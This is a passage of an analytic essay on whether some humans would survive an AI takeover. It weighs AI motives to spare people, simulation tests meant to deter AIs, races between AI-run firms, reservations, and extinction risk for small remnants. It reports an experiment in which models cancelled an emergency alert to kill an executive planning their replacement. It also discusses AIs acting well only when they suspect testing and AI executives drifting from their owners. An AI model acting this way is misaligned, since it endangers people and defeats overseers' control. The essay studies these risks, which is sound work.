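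Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means concern that would last as the AI became far more capable and reflected on its goals. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he traces human kindness to particular social conditions. People are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, which gives an advantage to those who care sincerely. An AI developed under different pressures might never come to care sincerely. He concedes that if this kind of caring turned out to be fairly easy to instil, AIs might cooperate with people even without sharing their tastes in art or humour.

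Soares also considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version. He suggests that people who decided to preserve nature might first change it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way might end up with altered copies, which he doesn't count as survivors. One of Greenblatt's commenters similarly compares an imitation of humanity that takes few resources to a plush toy that satisfies a wish for a pet.

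The kind of concern Greenblatt has in mind would be harder to satisfy with a copy. An AI that respected existing people's wishes would have to leave them alive, because almost none of them want to be replaced. A commenter on Soares's post describes a weaker concern that would still be enough for the AI to leave people a reservation. The AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid trampling on those it found.

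We can learn little about this from experiments on current models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, but some of them valued the wellbeing of certain AIs above that of certain people. The same year, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* put models in charge of a fictional company's email. An executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models canceled it in at least some trials, though Anthropic stressed that the situation was extremely contrived.

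Neither experiment tested whether a model that no longer needed anyone would give up a small share of its resources to keep humanity alive. Whether a model saves one fictional executive may not predict whether it would give up a 60-billionth of its resources for the species. A model might also behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Soares argued more broadly in 2023 that a language model's skill at predicting what a caring person would say is weak evidence that it cares. He expected any concern it did have to be for things that merely resemble what people value, and he expected the difference to become serious once the AI was very powerful.

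### Buyers elsewhere in the universe

AIs with no concern for people might still spare them to gain a reward from someone else. An expanding AI civilisation could eventually meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. Greenblatt also takes seriously *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had agreed on a deal. The AIs' trading partners could be distant aliens or, if quantum mechanics describes many branching worlds, humans who kept control of AI in another branch.

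Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brain scans and sell them to aliens. But he counts this as death followed by an exotic afterlife, and says it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone. Stored scans might also appeal to more buyers than a living population would, since some aliens might want people for a zoo or for research, and others might prefer an untouched copy to the descendants of people who had spent millions of years in captivity. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regarded as nearly as bad as death.

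The commenter on Redwood Research's site doubts all these motives. He gives about 1% to concern for people left over from training, 1% to trade with other human branches and 5 to 10% to trade with aliens. He expects that any training good enough to make AIs care about people properly would also have prevented the takeover. He thinks human survivors in other branches would be too rare to offer much. Even kind aliens, he argues, would have to care so much about humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for losing them.

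Soares calculates that if victory over AI were 75 coin flips away, humans would win in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². Ord counts 10²¹ to 10²³ stars within reach, so humans in the winning branches could hardly secure one star for those in the losing branches, even if they offered everything they had. The calculation depends entirely on the 75 coin flips, which Soares presents as an illustration.

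### An AI that might be in a test

Uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation could also make an AI cautious. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it should simulate many worlds that are about to develop powerful AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. Whenever a simulated AI seized power, the people running the simulation would watch what it did.

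To pass, the AI would have to alter itself so that it could never harm humans and would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before becoming intelligent enough to find out whether its world was real. The simulators would then give it ten real planets. An AI that harmed people, or first checked whether its world was real, could expect at best a server to run on.

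An AI in the real world couldn't tell whether it was being tested in this way. If it thought a test was more likely than not, it would do better to spare the Earth, since it would risk one planet for a probable gain of ten. Its goal would hardly matter, because planets are useful for almost anything. Matolcsi says he would also give two planets to an AI that killed many people but permanently left some human population alive and free.

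Matolcsi's post collects three objections from Soares. The first is that humanity may have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence, which Matolcsi finds far too pessimistic. The second is that the winners would have to guess what each AI wanted, a problem he thinks the simulations avoid. The third is that the winners might prefer to use their planets for something else. In reply, Matolcsi promises to provide planets from his own share of the future, and he expects that a few people with the same attitude would be enough.

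Ten planets may be too small an offer. If sparing the Earth delays the AI by a month, it loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars. An AI that valued every star equally would want at least that much in return, and more if it thought it was unlikely to be in a test. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give that much, but it could run far fewer tests with such large rewards, so an AI would have less reason to think it was in one.

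Matolcsi also requires the AI to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and the AI could promise that only if no rival was strong enough to resist it.

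## Does competition between AI-run firms and states remove that option?

If all AIs waited a month together, they would lose about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies they could reach. But a firm that waits alone also falls behind its rivals and may never catch up.

Suppose ten equal AI-run firms own all the world's industry and reinvest everything they make. One of them stops expanding for a month so that it can move people to safety. If industry doubles every month, that firm ends the month half as large as each of the others. All ten then grow at the same rate, so it stays half as large. In general, a firm that pauses for a time *d*, while industry doubles every *D*, falls to this fraction of its rivals' size:

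2^(−*d*/*D*)

| Industrial doubling time | Size compared with rivals after a one-month pause | After a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 12% | About 1 part in 100 billion |
| One month | 50% | 0.02% |
| Three months | 79% | 6% |
| One year | 94% | 50% |
| Two years | 97% | 71% |

The two columns match Greenblatt's guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay AIs by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

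If one of ten equal firms paused for a month while the others doubled in size, and the firms later divided the galaxies in proportion to their size, the firm that paused would get 5.3% of them instead of 10%. It would lose nearly half its share, about 28 billion times what it would lose if all ten firms paused. The AIs as a group would lose almost nothing, because the other nine firms would take what the tenth gave up.

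How badly a pause hurts a firm depends on how fast its rivals grow. By Binder's main estimate, industry doubles in one to two years, and a month's pause would leave the firm 3 to 6% smaller than its rivals. Human firms survive worse setbacks than that. The pause is ruinous only near his upper limit, where the energy supply doubles every ten days to a month. (Slower industry would probably also need longer to build the reservations, so the true difference may be smaller.)

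### What a racing firm could still afford

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists this kind of race among the reasons a weak motive might fail to save people. He says this applies only if the AIs cannot coordinate and keeping people alive would take a substantial share of the resources of any one AI that tried it.

The second condition often wouldn't hold for a small reservation, because a firm could build one without pausing. A sealed habitat for 10,000 people would need about 60 megawatts. For a firm with a tenth of today's world energy use, that is 0.003% of its supply. The habitat's needs stay fixed while the firm grows, so in the long run the firm would be only about 0.003% smaller than its rivals. With 1% of its energy, the firm could support more than three million people, but supporting all eight billion this way would take 24 times its entire supply.

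Competition therefore threatens the survival of billions of people much more than the survival of a remnant. Critch and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about whether even small sacrifices would gradually put an owner out of business. Critch expects firms that want only to acquire more resources to outcompete owners who also want to spend some on other things. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He says an owner that reinvests 95% of its income, when the average is 99%, would lose about half its share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share would fall by only about 31%.

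Critch answered that advantages too small to alarm a regulator still add up over time. He also thinks that owners who want influence will often invest in the most ruthless firms or copy them, which helps those firms spread. Christiano asked why ruthless firms would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human welfare could reinvest just as much now and spend later. That is a strong reply for owners who already have food and housing, but people who need food this year can't wait for the economy to grow 10,000-fold.

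### When the race becomes a war

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. AIs at war might have to expand quickly or seize resources from people to win. Expanding a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

With a one-month doubling time, two extra days of growth make a firm about 5% larger. By Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, fighting strength rises with the square of a force's size, so the firm would be about 10% stronger. A firm that had stopped growing for a month would have only a quarter of its enemy's strength and might never get the chance to rebuild.

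War could kill people as a side effect if the AIs took their farmland for factories or their fuel for weapons. AIs might also kill people on purpose because they worked for an enemy. Critch describes a slow war in which both sides build more and more robots to attack each other's citizens until nobody is left. But killing everyone on purpose would require hunting down even people of no military value. Expansion seems the likelier way for a war between AIs to kill everyone, because a war economy that grew without regard for the heat it produced could kill even isolated herders without targeting them.

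Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that AI would soon have no rivals and could spare people while giving up almost nothing. Human survival would then depend on whether it had any motive to spare them, and Soares doubts that it would.

### Whose restraint counts?

Economists usually assume that the supply of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help provide it, depends on the total that people contribute. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out two other possibilities. With a *weakest-link* good, the supply depends on the smallest contribution. For example, if each landowner on a low-lying island builds the dike on his own land, everyone's protection from flooding depends on the weakest dike. With a *best-shot* good, such as deflecting an asteroid, only the best single effort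 matters, so one country's success protects everyone.

Humanity survives if just one sympathetic owner succeeds in keeping a remnant alive on a reservation, which makes that remnant a "best-shot" good. But each sympathetic AI may leave the work to another. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people shirk most when only the best effort counts and least when the worst effort decides the result.

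A standard model called the volunteer's dilemma shows when shirking would be dangerous. Suppose five AIs each place a value *v* on human survival, and any of them can secure it by giving up *c*. Each holds back with a probability *p* that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Waiting loses the AI *v* only if the other four also hold back, so

*c* = *v* × *p*⁴

All five hold back about 0.02% of the time if *c* is a thousandth of *v*, and 42% of the time if *c* is half of *v*. A race would increase this risk if it raised *c*, which is what an AI gives up by acting. But AIs that could see one another's work would all hold back less often than the model predicts, because the last one able to help would know that no other AI had done so.

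Whether the climate stays tolerable depends on the total heat and long-lived gases from all sources. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Barrett sorts such problems by whose efforts determine the outcome. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, notes that countries could limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter. Wiping out polio, by contrast, requires every country to take part.

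Fast growth would make the climate much more like polio. Suppose the economy uses 100 times today's energy, and firms with 99% of it agree to stop growing. The remaining firms use about as much energy as the whole world does now. If their use doubled a little under ten times, the total could reach 1,000 times today's use, around the runaway greenhouse threshold. At 3% annual growth, that would take about 230 years, and the other firms would have plenty of time to respond. If the remaining firms' use doubled every year, the others would have less than ten years. An agreement could ignore small firms only if someone could stop them before they became large.

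The table applies these ideas to the main hazards.

| Hazard | Whose restraint people need | What one sympathetic owner could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of farmland | Whoever controls each field | Keep one valley under crops |
| Loss of river water | Everyone upstream | Hold the land around a river's source |
| Soot and reactive poisons | Everyone a week or two upwind | Choose a remote site or filter the air |
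| Waste heat | All large energy users together | Build an enclosed reservation and cool it |
| Long-lived greenhouse gases | All large emitters together | The same |
| Collectors that shade the Earth | Everyone able to put them there | Provide heating and lamps |
| War between AIs | Every armed neighbour | Defend the reservation |

People in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments had a reason to protect a weakest-link good, one whose level is set by the smallest contribution, because they benefited from it. Machines would benefit much less from a mild climate. They would have a reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect, but no comparable reason to keep the climate suitable for growing wheat in India.

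### Could the AIs agree to hold back?

In Critch's fast story, three automated organisations avoid conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into fortified sectors. If AIs can agree on borders, they could presumably also agree on limits to heat and pollution.

Borders are easy to agree on, though, because each organisation gains by not fighting, can see when another crosses the line, and can defend its own side. A limit on waste heat would be harder to agree on, because it would restrict what each organisation does inside its own sector, mainly for the benefit of people who aren't party to the deal. The AIs' skill at bargaining won't protect people unless at least one of the AIs asks for that.

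One organisation that cares about people might be enough to spare them. If one of three equal organisations cared slightly about people, it could offer the other two some of its resources to join a month's pause. Pausing would lose each of them about one part in 60 billion of its future resources, so the caring organisation could compensate both with one part in 30 billion of its own. That is little to give up, even for an organisation that cares only slightly. If the AIs can make a deal that they all trust, competition doesn't remove the option of sparing people.

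The AIs would have good reason to suspect one another, because with a one-month doubling time, an organisation that secretly kept building during a pause would be twice as large as the others after a month. But rapid expansion is hard to hide, since factories give off heat that satellites can detect. The AIs would have to agree to limit growth before their combined industry reached the runaway threshold. From today's level, that would take about ten months if industry doubled every month, or ten years if it doubled every year. The limit would have to last as long as anyone could resume growth on Earth, even if most industry had moved into space.

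Human treaties offer some evidence of what helps states cooperate. The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Anomaly explains that Barrett credits this success to the treaty's trade sanctions, which applied to non-members once enough countries had joined. The Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gas emissions from only the 38 wealthiest countries, which gave more than 150 others an incentive to leave the cuts to them. Anomaly adds that CFCs had cheap substitutes, whereas clean energy was expensive at the time and powerful energy firms stood to lose most of their business.

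An agreement on sulphur hexafluoride would resemble the Montreal Protocol, since a firm gives up very little by sealing its electrical switches. An agreement on waste heat would be more like the Kyoto Protocol because it would limit growth. Trade sanctions could work well among companies that depend on one another for parts, but they would do little against an organisation that made everything it needed inside its own sector.

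Critch expects AI-run companies to be much better at agreeing to increase production than at agreeing to protect people. In his account, every board wishes the others would slow down, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that governments would stand by. A few powers dominate the world economy, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argues that honest AI advisers would warn these powers' leaders that an unregulated race would kill the leaders too. Those powers could give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller competitors.

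Shulman's argument seems convincing as long as people still govern those powers and their AIs tell them the truth. He concedes that the situation could change if AI let small firms and countries match the superpowers. Leaders who had seen a system perform well at other tasks could also hand it control even though it bargains badly. After an AI takeover, there would be no human leaders for the AIs to warn.

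### Owners who are people

People might also protect themselves with money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power. Pay for human work has made up around 60% of US output for more than a century. If AI took over that work, people could still live on shares, redistribution or a basic income. They might be richer than today while steadily losing influence. In a worse case, AIs would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable.

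Only a few owners need to keep their land for humanity to survive. Crops on 10 to 20 square kilometres could feed 10,000 people. If solar panels would earn $35,000 a hectare each year, a family that kept that much land under crops would give up $35 million to $70 million a year, which some families are already rich enough to afford. Land would become more expensive as solar panels spread, but owners who also held shares in the expanding companies would have more to spend.

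Christiano asked Critch why those companies would stop serving their shareholders. An automated company could trade and expand as fast as any other and still pay its profits to its owners. If food became desperately short, a company that did what its owners wanted would put as much effort into growing food as into building factories.

Critch replied that the companies would drift away from their owners gradually. At first, the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board and adjusts its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that it will then make more decisions the board dislikes, but the board accepts this because rivals are doing the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in which companies hand decisions to AI to avoid an immediate economic disadvantage, and people gradually lose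 the skills they would need to take back control.

Christiano thinks a company that keeps its board content while taking actions that lead to the board's death is a plain case of misaligned AI. He is right that Critch's story needs both competition and AIs that badly fail their owners. Competition may still explain why owners keep using such systems. But for everyone to die, AIs would have to fail their owners this way at nearly every company. If the AIs at one large company kept serving its owners, the owners could have them build a reservation.

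A loyal AI could also defend the reservation. It would only have to make an attack more trouble than the land was worth, even if its rivals combined were stronger. How much force that takes depends on whether future weapons favour attackers or defenders, which nobody knows. Force couldn't keep out heat or greenhouse gases, so the AI would still have to enclose the reservation if others overheated the planet.

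Human owners might also need to keep the AIs willing to work for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers corporations that people own and AIs run, and suggests that an owner could pay the AIs a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. An AI with a legal income would have some reason to uphold the rules that protect property, including the owner's. But the arrangement could also speed up human disempowerment by giving AIs control of a large part of the economy. The paper answers this objection partly with redistribution and political measures.

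All of this depends on property rights lasting. An owner with a 1% chance of losing the land each year would have a 37% chance of keeping it for a century and a 5% chance of keeping it for three centuries. If ten such estates faced independent risks, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one survived for three centuries. The risks might not be independent, since a single collapse of the legal system could end all ten estates.

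### Could the law set land aside?

Governments could ban industry from large areas before the AI economy had a use for them. Antarctica shows that this can work when few people have much to lose. An international protocol has banned mining there since 1998, but mining under so much ice would be difficult and expensive anyway. A ban on building solar farms in the Punjab or Iowa would face much stronger pressure.

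Some of that pressure would come from competition between governments. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a version of the production web in which some people ask their governments to shut it down and return to an economy built around humans. The governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on those companies to live. Protecting land might be easier than shutting everything down, because a government wouldn't have to cut off anyone's food. But it would still have to enforce the boundary against companies that might be stronger than its army.

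Governments might also stop caring whether people survived. Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to give citizens a say. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the text that AI models process, compares such states with countries that rely on oil revenue. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their labour.

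That description doesn't fit Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have long spent oil money on public jobs, health care and cheap fuel. So a government can keep people comfortable without relying on their taxes or giving them much power. But these governments still need human soldiers and officials, and they have to worry about revolts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most brutal states of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A state with robot soldiers and officials wouldn't depend on people in this way.

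Legal protection would therefore have to start while governments still depended on people and last after that dependence ended. *Position* similarly argues for passing its tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. A law that gave people land and shares directly could last longer, because they would then have some means of defending it.

### Owners who would accept extinction

Another reason Critch doubts that owners would protect humanity is that he thinks some of them wouldn't mind if it died out. In 2024 he gave the name *successionism* to the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humans within our lifetimes. Some successionists might think humanity deserves to disappear or regard AIs as its children. Others might care more about their own goals, as a tobacco company puts profits ahead of its customers' lungs.

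Critch expects 1 to 10% of people to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving humans. He expects these people to gain power as this happens, until they die too. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already accept human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on his impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey, and people who say such things in conversation might not act on them. Still, obedient AI wouldn't solve the problem of people who accept extinction, because an AI could faithfully serve an owner who didn't care whether humanity survived.

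One reply to Critch was that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. That is reassuring for a local reservation, since only one of them has to succeed, but a minority could be enough to cause a climate disaster. If successionists owned 5% of the world's industry and kept expanding while everyone else stopped, they would match the rest after a little over four doublings. The majority could stop them by force, but would have about four months to do so if the successionists' industry doubled every month, or four years if it doubled every year.

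Critch mainly proposes strengthening industries that serve people but are of little use to machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. He wants them to gain enough from AI to keep pace with mining, manufacturing and the other industries that machines need. Companies that serve people would then have the money and motive to lobby for laws that keep people alive. He co-founded a health care company partly for this reason.

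Several readers doubted that it would work. One asked how people could keep political influence without economic or military power, and Critch agreed that they would need to keep some of that power. Another expected AI-run industries to take all the resources, leaving none for hospitals even if people still staffed them.

Farming gives his proposal some support, because it shows that an industry can have far more political influence than its size suggests. Farming makes up less than 2% of the European Union's economy, yet receives around a third of the EU's budget. But European farmers have that influence largely because they vote and can block roads with tractors. Neither would matter much to a government that no longer depended on people, so human-serving industries would have to use their influence early to secure land, shares and some means of protecting them.

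## Would a small surviving population last?

Any land that people managed to secure would have to keep them alive for centuries. The researcher John-Clark Levin doubts that many outcomes would leave people in that position. He expects superintelligent AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, and puts the chance of anything in between at less than one in ten. He sees few stable situations in which AIs kill billions of people and then leave the rest alone.

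### Levin's case for two clusters

Levin thinks people would resist desperately if industry began to heat the oceans, and would either defeat the AIs in time or provoke the AIs into exterminating them. For billions to die as a side effect while others lived, AIs would have to take power almost instantly and care about people just enough to choose a gentler way of disarming them, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards.

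People would probably resist, but that doesn't mean AIs would exterminate them. A population loses the ability to fight long before its last member dies, and AIs that wanted only to protect their factories could stop there. The "right amount" of care also covers a wide range. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts a motive as large if an AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people, and he thinks less than a billionth would probably be enough to preserve the Earth. AIs anywhere in the million-fold range between those figures might kill most people while seizing power, to make victory more certain, and then spare the rest.

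Levin also argues that defences hold for a while and then fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. But some people can survive even when a defence fails. Medieval Europe had no effective treatment for the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of the population. In the century or so after Europeans reached the Americas, the native population fell by around 90%, mostly through disease, and its descendants now number in the tens of millions. Genocides have left survivors too, but often only because another army defeated the killers, and perhaps nobody could defeat the AIs.

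An indifferent economy would cause this kind of sudden failure mainly in cities, where people buy nearly all their food.

Another part of the case is that few combinations of power and intent would kill only about half of humanity. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, people could destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over, and Levin expects AIs to gain a similar excess of killing power. He adds that machines can tolerate many more climates than people can. The nuclear example is weak, since the countries with those weapons have not used them to kill everyone. His point about climate is stronger. An economy that doubled every year would go from taking half the farmland to all of it in a year, so it would pass quickly through the stage where half of humanity was dead. For a large minority to survive, something would have to stop the expansion, such as a shortage of copper, a move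 into space, or an AI that wanted people to live.

Levin also expects some rogue AIs to be irrational. He says that when today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, so a future AI might exterminate humanity even if doing so badly harmed the AI itself. This weakens the argument that AIs would spare people because they would lose little by it. But an erratic AI might also stop before it had killed everyone, or be defeated.

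### The airliner comparison

Levin illustrates the two clusters with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only crashes within a narrow range of speeds and angles kill about half the passengers.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001) covers 568 airline accidents from 1983 to 2000. In 528 of them, more than 80% of the people on board survived, and in 34, fewer than 20% did. Only six accidents fell in between, which is the pattern Levin describes.

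However, in most of these accidents nobody's life was ever in danger. The NTSB also lists 26 serious passenger accidents, which involved a fire, at least one serious injury or death, and heavy damage to the aircraft. Sorting them by the thresholds that Levin uses for humanity gives a different picture:

| Share of people on board who died | Number of serious accidents |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 7 |
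| 1 to 99% | 12 |
| Over 99% | 7 |

The middle group is the largest, and only six of the 26 accidents killed everyone. In the seventh accident in the bottom row, a 1987 crash near Detroit, one person out of 155 survived. The same share of humanity would be more than 50 million people.

There is a case for comparing with either set of figures. Levin's odds cover every way superintelligent AI might turn out, including futures in which it stays under control or is benevolent, and those futures resemble the many harmless accidents in the full list. An economy that has already begun to destroy what people need to survive seems closer to the serious accidents.

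The proportions also depend on engineering. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found that accidents had become more survivable over time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the share of US airline accidents that killed somebody fell from 12.5% in 1983–2000 to 4.1% in 2001–2017. Preparation could presumably change the odds for humanity too.

Overheating the planet would endanger everyone at once because everyone shares the same atmosphere, while losing farmland would put many separate groups in trouble at different times.

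### How a takeover could kill only some people

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people than powerful ones. Failed attempts could also kill many people before any AI succeeded, for example by releasing a pandemic. Having more rogue AIs would make it more likely that one of them gained from mass death. But AIs that needed human allies for a time would have a reason to limit the killing.

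Any of these causes could kill many people without killing nearly everyone. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to leave some survivors in about 40% of the cases where it kills a large share of humanity.

He and Levin disagree less about the fate of the last few thousand people than about the fate of billions. Levin's worst cluster of outcomes includes both extinction and a tiny fraction of humanity living on in zoo-like conditions, so even if every step of his argument is right, it doesn't establish that nobody would survive. But if he is right, the fate of a tiny remnant matters more, because there would seldom be a larger group of survivors.

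### What could end a remnant later

Expansion might resume. An economy that had stopped growing for lack of copper could start again once its AIs learned to use more aluminium. Greenblatt points out that if only some of the AIs in power want rapid growth, it will happen unless the others make a deal with them or fight them. A single new AI that gained power and wanted rapid growth could therefore end an arrangement that had protected people for centuries.

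The AIs' aims might also change as they built their successors. Suppose they designed a new generation every year, and each generation had a 99% chance of inheriting the previous one's slight concern for people. The concern would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. A goal that took up a billionth of an AI's resources would be easy to lose in a redesign, although AIs that wanted to keep it could check for it.

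A war between AIs could kill people whom neither side meant to harm. Something similar happened to captive Przewalski's horses, wild horses from the steppes of central Asia, in the Second World War. The war was not fought over horses, but only 31 remained in Western zoos and parks afterward, and nine of those could breed, according to *An Update on Status and Conservation of the Przewalski’s Horse*.

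A surviving population could also die out peacefully by having too few children. At 1.4 children per woman, about the recent average in the European Union, each generation is roughly two-thirds the size of the one before. At that rate, ten thousand people would dwindle to about 170 in ten generations, or around 300 years. People in a comfortable reservation might well have small families, as people in rich countries do now, but farmers who needed their children's labour probably wouldn't.

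Equipment failure would threaten people in shelters most, since their spare parts would run out within a century or two. People in a reservation would also depend on machines, but the AIs could easily repair those for as long as they chose to.

### A small risk every year

These dangers add up. If a remnant faces the same risk of dying out, *r*, every year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is

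(1 − *r*)^*t*

If a population's risk of extinction is 0.1% each year, it has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of surviving 300 years and a 50% chance of surviving 693 years.

| Yearly risk | Extinct within 300 years | Extinct within 1,000 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 10% | 6,900 years |
| 0.1% | 26% | 63% | 690 years |
| 0.3% | 59% | 95% | 230 years |
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 69 years |

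Nobody knows which row would apply. Five separate dangers of one in 5,000 a year would add up to 0.1% a year. At any constant risk, however small, the population would eventually die out.

The risk might fall over time, though. Once most industry had moved into space, the AIs would gain relatively little by taking the last habitable valleys. The next table compares a constant risk with two that fall.

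| Yearly risk | Extinct within 300 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 26% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% for 30 years, then 0.01% | 28% | 33% | 73% |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The three cases are almost indistinguishable after 300 years, so they would count as nearly the same under Greenblatt's definition, which includes only deaths within 300 years of a takeover. But in the last case, the surviving population has about a 75% chance of lasting indefinitely, because the yearly risks shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds about 0.3.

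Moving the AI economy into space would reduce only some of the dangers. It would relieve the pressure on land and the climate, but it wouldn't raise the human birth rate or keep the AIs' aims stable. If the AIs later wanted the Sun's material, the risk would rise again. People would also have to survive the expansion first. A small population facing a 10% risk of extinction each year for fifteen years would have only about a one in five chance of lasting long enough to benefit.

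People who survived for a long time would have some reason for confidence. Suppose that at the start their yearly risk of extinction was equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. After 300 years, they could be about 95% sure that it was 0.01%, because a population facing a 1% risk would probably have died out by then.

### Species that live only in captivity

Some species survive only in zoos and botanic gardens. In *Extinct in the Wild* (2023), Smith, Abeli and colleagues traced 95 species that had survived only in human care at some time since 1950. By 2022, 12 had wild populations again, 11 had died out, and the other 72 still survived only in human care.

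Those figures give a rough lower limit for the yearly risk. If all 95 species had depended on captivity for the whole period, 11 losses would be about 0.16% a year. Many depended on it for less time, so the true rate was higher. Even at 0.16%, a population would have a 38% chance of dying out within 300 years.

Several of the losses were almost certain from the start. The Pinta giant tortoise was down to one male, Lonesome George, and the po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird, to one captive that died after 78 days. But disease also killed species that had seemed safer. An outbreak in breeding facilities wiped out a South American freshwater snail in 2011, and fungal infections killed the last seedlings and cuttings of the St Helena olive. Smith and colleagues found that half the surviving animal species they could count had fewer than 500 individuals in zoos, and that most animal species lived at four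 or fewer institutions.

Small populations of other species have lasted surprisingly well. The Socorro dove, from an island off Mexico, has been in captivity for about 37 generations, which would take people around a thousand years. The black-footed ferret of North America descends from about seven animals. *Evolving conservation* reports that well over 11,000 have been born since 1987, though only about 650 are alive today.

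Inbreeding looks less dangerous for people than these numbers suggest. The first European zoo breeding programmes aimed to preserve 90% of a species' genetic variety for 200 years in isolation, according to *Genomics‐informed management of ex situ populations*. Human generations are long, so about 40 breeding adults could meet that standard if their number held steady.

*Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by the same biologist, suggests that continuing threats matter more than small numbers. It examined 141 bird and mammal species that had fallen below 50 individuals in the wild since 1950. Outcomes differed greatly depending on whether people had helped the species directly, for example by breeding them in captivity or killing invasive predators.

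| | Species | Recovered to at least 100 | Died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With direct help | 51 | 61% | 12% |
| Without direct help | 90 | 2% | 37% |

Conservationists may have chosen the easier cases, so their help may have mattered less than it appears from the table. Still, Smith and colleagues found only two species that died out despite efforts to deal with what was killing them, and those efforts had done little to reduce the threat in either case. Seven species recovered after disappearing from the wild, including the European bison, which now numbers over 6,000.

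A small group of human survivors in a refuge would resemble the species that get no help, since it could do little about the industry around it. But people can treat diseases, plan marriages to avoid inbreeding and anticipate threats. Animals depend on their keepers for all of this, and American zoos carry out only about a fifth of the recommendations to breed particular individuals.

People in a reservation would depend on keepers with far weaker motives than zookeepers have, and even keepers who care can fail. Conservationists knew for more than a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, was in trouble, but by the time they agreed to capture some, it was too late to save the species. The Catarina pupfish, a Mexican spring fish, was split among several keepers, which probably hid how serious its decline had become. Several AIs that each cared slightly about humanity could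 overlook a human decline in the same way.

The record of captive species also includes only those that people took in, so it is evidence about how long a reservation might last, but not about whether AIs would create one.

Returning to the wild is even harder to compare. The bison came back because people wanted them back and had forests to put them in. The Guam kingfisher survived in captivity, but Guam is still unsafe for it because the snakes that wiped it out there live all over the island.

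## How do the published probabilities change with the definition, and what depends on it?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven published estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The eleven people don't all mean the same thing by "doom", which can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

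Paul Christiano is on the list at 46%. He published that figure in April 2023 as his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he gave a 22% chance that the AIs people build take over, a 20% chance that most humans die within those ten years, and an 11% chance that most die because of an AI takeover. The last figure is about a quarter of the 46%, and it still includes outcomes in which some people survive. It is also half of the 22%, which fits his remark in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover has about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths.

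### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

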